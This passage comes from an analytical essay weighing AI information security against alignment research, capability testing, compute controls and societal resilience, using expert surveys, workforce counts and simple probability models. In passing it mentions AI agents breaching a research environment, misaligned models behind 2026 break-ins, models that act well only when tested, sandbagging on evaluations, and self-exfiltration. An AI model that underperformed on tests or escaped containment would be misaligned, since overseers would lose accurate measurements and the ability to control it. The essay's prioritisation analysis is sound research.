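| Expected good without the recruit | 81 | 12 |
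| **Good the recruit adds** | **19** | **38** |

The recruit adds twice as much by joining the non-profit, even though the company job does twice as much good. This assumes that the candidate who misses out on the job does nothing useful instead. If that person does 30 units of good at another AI company, the recruit adds 46 at the first company and 47 at the non-profit. When experts are scarce, filling one job frees somebody else to fill another, so it matters less which job a recruit takes and more whether the recruit adds to the number of experts. One reader of the 2019 post decided to apply for a six-month placement as a security engineer at Google, which probably added more than an existing security engineer would have by changing employers.

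Zabel and Muehlhauser expected recruits who cared about catastrophes to do better than equally experienced replacements, partly because they would focus more on state attackers. 80,000 Hours has since weakened this argument by advising that security experts can learn what they need to know about AI much faster than AI specialists can learn security. If so, an experienced replacement could soon catch up on the special dangers of AI, while an enthusiastic beginner might take years to become as good an engineer. Caring about catastrophes would still help with work that depends on motivation, such as choosing an unfashionable problem or arguing for a precaution that slows the company down.

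AI may also do some of the work that beginners would have done. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems at OpenAI now sort almost all initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them. AI also searches the company's systems for routes an attacker could use, while people remain responsible for decisions with serious consequences. Experienced engineers who can judge what the AI finds may therefore become more valuable, and recruits whose main skill is reading alerts may become less valuable. 80,000 Hours already sees far more junior than senior people in the field, and says experienced managers are valuable because they can direct junior staff.

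## How does security compare with other ways of reducing AI risk?

Holden Karnofsky sorts the ways of improving our odds with advanced AI into four groups: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. In the 80,000 Hours compilation, he says that in almost every story he can think of where the future goes well, nobody evil steals the AI model's weights. This is a good reason to think somebody must work on security, but it doesn't show that the next recruit should, because most of those stories presumably also require somebody to solve alignment.

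To choose between them, we need to know which part of the risk each measure addresses, whether anyone can tell if it is working, and how many people already do it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a classification of ways to reduce AI risk, puts security and alignment under one broad heading but treats them as separate kinds of measure. This table adds three alternatives:

| Measure | Part of the risk it addresses | How people can check progress |
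|---|---|---|
| Information security | Theft, tampering, and AI systems that exceed their permissions | Pay skilled attackers to try to break in |
| Alignment research | AI systems with aims their developers didn't intend | Test models' behaviour and study their inner workings |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Developers and governments not knowing what a model can do | Compare test results with what the model later does |
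| Control of computing power | Groups that train or run dangerous models without permission | Count chips and inspect data centres |
| Preparing society for misuse | Harm from people who already have a capable model | Count the defences in place and run drills |

### What the alternatives can and can't do

Alignment research deals directly with a model's aims, so it matters even if nobody steals or misuses the model. But its progress is hard to check, because a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's audits before release did not detect the misalignment that led to the 2026 break-ins.

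Chaver thinks security has an advantage over other technical safety work, which she considers more speculative, because its problems are well defined and capable people have already developed many of the techniques. She also expects security work to depend less on how AI systems are built. Research on the inner workings of today's models may not apply to a different design, but a limit on outgoing data would slow the theft of any large file.

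Tests for dangerous abilities make a model safer only if people act on the results. For example, a test might show that a model could help a beginner make a weapon, so its developer should guard it more closely. A bad test can make a model seem safer than it is. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) discusses "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could, and adds that developers can have a reason to understate a model's abilities if regulators set limits. One concern among the people surveyed was that researchers may find abilities they already suspect but will struggle to find those nobody has thought of.

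Control of computing power means limiting who can get advanced chips and checking what they do with them. A stolen model still needs chips, so these controls could help stop people from using stolen models at scale, which Chaver gives as an example of a useful project. They would do little against a criminal planning a single attack.

Monitoring could also make security more effective. Karnofsky suggests that a system for catching people who train dangerous models could also look for people who steal them, with severe consequences for anyone caught. A state would then have to steal a model without anyone finding out, which is harder than just stealing it.

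In the same interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that if nobody can secure powerful models, the answer might be not to train them. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't much of a plan unless everyone in the world agreed to it forever. Governments that wanted such an agreement would probably need to control computing power to enforce it, and they would still need to secure existing models.

Preparing society for misuse includes fixing software faster, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling masks. These measures protect people equally well whether an attacker stole a model or downloaded a similar one, so they remain useful when open-weight models catch up. They would help much less against a hostile AI system, or a state with a large lead in AI, that could keep finding new ways to attack.

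### Who already does the work?

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, by a rough count of staff at about 70 organisations. Another 500 or so worked on governance, advocacy and other non-technical projects. The count probably missed many academics, and people at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety groups. A researcher at one university centre said it had about 18 technical safety staff, but the count included only 10.

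One recruit enlarges the technical AI safety workforce by about 0.17%. If about 50 people work full-time on Chaver's security shortlist, one recruit enlarges that workforce by 2%, about twelve times as much. If 300 security staff at AI companies do the same work as those 50, the difference falls to less than twofold.

The twelvefold figure also comes from comparing a narrow field with a broad one. Of the 600 people in technical safety, roughly 120 worked at organisations that mainly study models' inner workings, and roughly 100 at three organisations that specialise in testing. Chaver's field of 50 people looks about half as crowded as either of those groups, a much smaller advantage than twelvefold. She also counts 70 to 80 people measuring AI systems' hacking skills alone, and only 20 to 30 working on ways to verify what computers are doing.

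Funding figures are even harder to divide between security and other work. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, gave about $409 million in 2025 and is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, but that total doesn't show how much went to security.

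Some individual commitments give an idea of the sums involved:

- **Alignment:** The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, has pooled over £27 million from companies, philanthropists and others.
- **Control of untrusted AI:** Coefficient Giving is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Redwood is best known for research on AI control, which sits between alignment and security.
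- **Preparing society:** The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes defences against biological and computer attacks. By 1 November it hadn't published a list of them.
- **Security:** The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The inspectors would look for risks such as leaks and escapes from sandboxes.

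Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses, but they do suggest that none of these fields lacks rich supporters.

### How do experts rank the options?

O'Brien and colleagues carried out the most useful survey for this comparison between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical research that they knew about, and 53 did so. The survey listed 105 areas and asked how strongly people agreed with two statements about each, on a scale from 1 to 5:

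1. **Importance:** Solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
2. **Tractability:** Another $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a measure of each area's promise. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. These are some of the results:

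| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 5 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 |
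| Securing weights and managing keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31 |
| Debate, an alignment method in which AI systems argue before a judge | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
| Monitoring built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 12.50 | 49 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 58 |

The experts thought securing weights was exactly as important as testing hacking ability, and ranked it much lower only because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. That doubt is reasonable for hardware and data centres. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend small grants for testing and larger, two-to-five-year programmes for infrastructure security.

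A donor with $10 million should probably take the low tractability scores seriously. The scores are less relevant to an engineer joining an AI company, because the company already has the computers and staff that a small research project would struggle to pay for.

The rankings are also very rough. Only four people rated the security of weights. If one of them had given it one more point for tractability, it would have risen from 31st to 22nd. People rated areas within their own expertise, so their ratings could be more optimistic than outsiders' would be. Data centre security was among the areas they disagreed about most, and RAND's experts had also disagreed about the highest security levels.

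The survey's definition of severe harm includes events far smaller than a global catastrophe. Someone who worries mainly about human extinction might give more weight to alignment, or to keeping the most powerful models away from states. The survey also left out governance, so it can't be used to compare technical research with export controls on chips or with most ways of preparing society.

*AI Security Priorities* reports similar results from within the security field. Fourteen workshop participants scored the importance of possible projects, and seven other experts judged how difficult they would be. Confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for weights were both among the ten most important projects, but neither was among the ten most cost-effective. Projects on AI agents ranked higher for cost-effectiveness. A framework for managing the risks from agents came fourth, and a study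 of how AI systems might attack the infrastructure they run on came fifth.

Experts in earlier surveys also favoured testing. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% at least somewhat agreed with dangerous capability tests, outside audits and red-teaming. Because nearly everyone supported these measures, the answers don't show which should come first. The experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) emphasised external scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency. Experts may favour testing partly because it is fairly cheap and helps people decide what else to do.

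Another approach is to identify the worst risks first, then ask what would reduce them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, they gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. Even with practical precautions, they put the chance above 10% for that risk and four others, including weapons and cyberattacks. These estimates are opinions, and the survey's definition of catastrophe includes financial losses of more than $100 billion.

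We can't use this result to decide how to divide people between security and alignment, because Saeri and colleagues define dangerous capabilities to include harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidents. Supporters of several measures could therefore claim the same 21.5%. We can still only guess what share of AI risk depends on theft.

### How much of the risk has to run through theft?

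Even without knowing that share, we can work out how large it must be for security to be the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 recruits to security would remove 5% of the risk that runs through theft, and that 100 recruits to alignment would remove 0.6% of all AI risk. If each recruit within a field contributes equally:

**Security:** 5% ÷ 50 = 0.1% of theft risk per recruit

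**Alignment:** 0.6% ÷ 100 = 0.006% of all AI risk per recruit

Security removes more risk per person only if theft accounts for more than 6% of the total, because 6% of 0.1% is 0.006%. This is what 50 recruits would achieve in either field:

| Share of AI risk that runs through theft | Total risk removed by security recruits | Total risk removed by alignment recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
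| 6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.3% |

Many people who worry about model theft would say it accounts for more than 6% of all AI risk. But that threshold is low because the example assumes that security recruits make unusually fast progress on their part of the problem. If the 50 recruits remove only 1% of the theft risk, because states find another way in, the threshold rises to 30%. If half of the harm from theft would have happened anyway as rivals caught up, the 6% threshold doubles to 12%.

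Counting only theft, however, undervalues security. Chaver points out that much security work helps against rogue AI systems, states and terrorists. Suppose the same 50 recruits also remove 1% of the risk from AI systems that escape human control, and that this risk makes up 30% of all AI risk. They would remove 0.3% of all AI risk in this way, as much as 50 alignment recruits would, even if nobody ever tried to steal a model.

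### Is security worth more if alignment succeeds or if it fails?

The calculation above treats security and alignment as separate problems, but if a good outcome requires both, success at one changes the value of the other. As in the reply to Stein-Perlman's claim about leaks, we can multiply the two chances of success. If *a* is the chance that the model is aligned and *t* is the chance of theft:

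**Chance of a good outcome** = *a* × (1 − *t*)

Cutting the chance of theft by 10 percentage points raises the chance of a good outcome by 5 points if *a* is 50%, but by only 2 points if *a* is 20%. Protecting a model from theft is therefore worth more when the model is likely to be safe in its developer's hands. In this calculation, security and alignment each make the other more valuable.

Security against AI systems themselves works the other way. An aligned model doesn't need barriers to stop it from attacking anyone. If it isn't aligned, people may still avoid a catastrophe by containing it. Let *c* be the chance that containment works when it is needed, and leave thieves out of the calculation:

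**Chance of a good outcome** = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Containment matters only in the (1 − *a*) of cases in which alignment has failed, so it is a substitute for alignment. This table shows how much an extra 10 percentage points of success at each kind of security would add to the chance of a good outcome:

| Chance that the model is aligned | Gain from preventing theft | Gain from better containment |
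|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 80% | 8 points | 2 points |

This explains an apparent disagreement. Someone who thinks mostly about thieves can reasonably say that security depends on successful alignment research, while Chaver says her shortlist matters most if nobody solves alignment before AI becomes dangerous. Each is right about a different attacker, and Chaver's shortlist covers both attackers.

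Good containment also makes preventing theft more valuable. Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of succeeding, and containment has a 50% chance of working if alignment fails. The developer then has a 60% chance of avoiding a catastrophe with its own copy (20% plus half of the remaining 80%). If any theft would lead to catastrophe, cutting the chance of theft by 10 percentage points raises the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by 6 points, compared with 2 if the developer had no containment. Someone pessimistic about alignment can therefore still care a lot about theft, if they think a careful developer can contain a misaligned model and a thief probably won't.

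The formulas describe a single period. Over several years, containment can also help alignment, because it lets researchers study a model they don't yet trust.

### How soon will dangerous AI arrive?

People who expect dangerous AI within two or three years should favour measures that work quickly. Fundamental alignment research and specialised hardware for guarding model weights may not be ready by then. A company needs much less time to reduce the number of staff with access to its weights, limit outgoing data and monitor its AI agents. Testing also seems useful on short timelines, since its results can affect the next release.

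If dangerous AI is 15 years away, projects that take longer to produce results become more attractive. The weights that a security team guards today will probably be obsolete long before then, whereas a discovery about how to align AI might still be useful. Someone who expects such a long wait and wants to work on security should probably choose work with lasting results, such as better hardware, technical standards or training other engineers. Better AI models may also make it cheaper to secure weights later, though attackers will have better models too.

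Timelines also matter to newcomers because training uses up some of the time available. Suppose a career changer needs three years of training to become useful, and an experienced engineer can start now. If the work has to be done within ten years, the career changer can contribute seven years and the engineer ten, but if it has to be done within two, the engineer can contribute two years and the career changer none.

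Political support can also affect which measures are ready in time. Tantum Collins, another guest in the 80,000 Hours compilation, agreed with Wiblin that strong cybersecurity for leading models could attract a broad coalition. People concerned with national security and people concerned with human extinction both want to keep dangerous technology from adversaries and terrorists. But some of them worry that very strong security could concentrate power or provoke an attack, so the coalition may be broader for keeping out criminals than for keeping out states.

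### What if you would be much better at one of them?

Individual ability can easily outweigh a moderate difference between fields. Suppose the average recruit does 1 unit of good in alignment and 2 in security. A researcher who is three times as effective as the average alignment recruit, but half as effective as the average security recruit, would do 3 units of good in alignment and 1 in security.

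Many experienced security engineers could spend years retraining for alignment research and end up as average researchers, even though their current skills are scarce. Karnofsky said that demand for security staff was "crazily out ahead of the supply", and that because security is a relatively mature field, people can learn it elsewhere and then apply it to AI. Alignment researchers have fewer places to gain experience outside AI safety.

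Security work also includes very different jobs. Chaver would rather see someone with hardware experience develop protections for data centres than write monitoring software for AI companies. She thinks experts in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has certain properties) could help reach very high standards of security. Academic security researchers could help with this too, although they aren't always easy to fit into practical projects.

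Chaver expects that people whose first choice of security problem turns out to be intractable could switch fairly easily to another on her shortlist, because the techniques overlap. An engineer who is unsure whether to worry more about spies or AI agents can therefore start with work that helps against both, such as controls on outgoing data.

### Splitting people and money

A person usually has to choose one job, but a large funder can support several measures. The most common reason to split a budget is diminishing returns, but splitting can make sense even without diminishing returns if the measures make each other more effective.

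Suppose alignment and protection from theft each have a 20% chance of success, and a funder can divide 40 more percentage points between them. If it adds all 40 to alignment, the chance that both succeed is 60% × 20%, or 12%. If it adds 20 to each, the chance is 40% × 40%, or 16%.

For alignment and containment, where success at either is enough, the same funder would do slightly better to fund only one. Putting all 40 points into either gives a 68% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 64% for an even split. In practice, diminishing returns could easily reverse this difference, since the second 20 points will probably cost more than the first 20.

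Some people argue against portfolios on the grounds that if one kind of work is far better than the rest, everyone who can do it should. They would be right if that work stayed far better however many people joined. Uncertainty about which measure is best doesn't alone refute their argument, because a funder could still back whichever looked best on average. But that uncertainty is a reason to pay for some research and small trials before committing most of a budget.

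Individuals and small donors should also consider what everyone else is doing. A donor who thinks security should get a fifth of all spending might give it everything if it currently gets a twentieth, or nothing if it already gets a third. Coefficient Giving directs so much money that it largely determines the overall split. Someone with $100,000 could hardly change it, and would probably do more good by finding a promising project that the large funders have overlooked.
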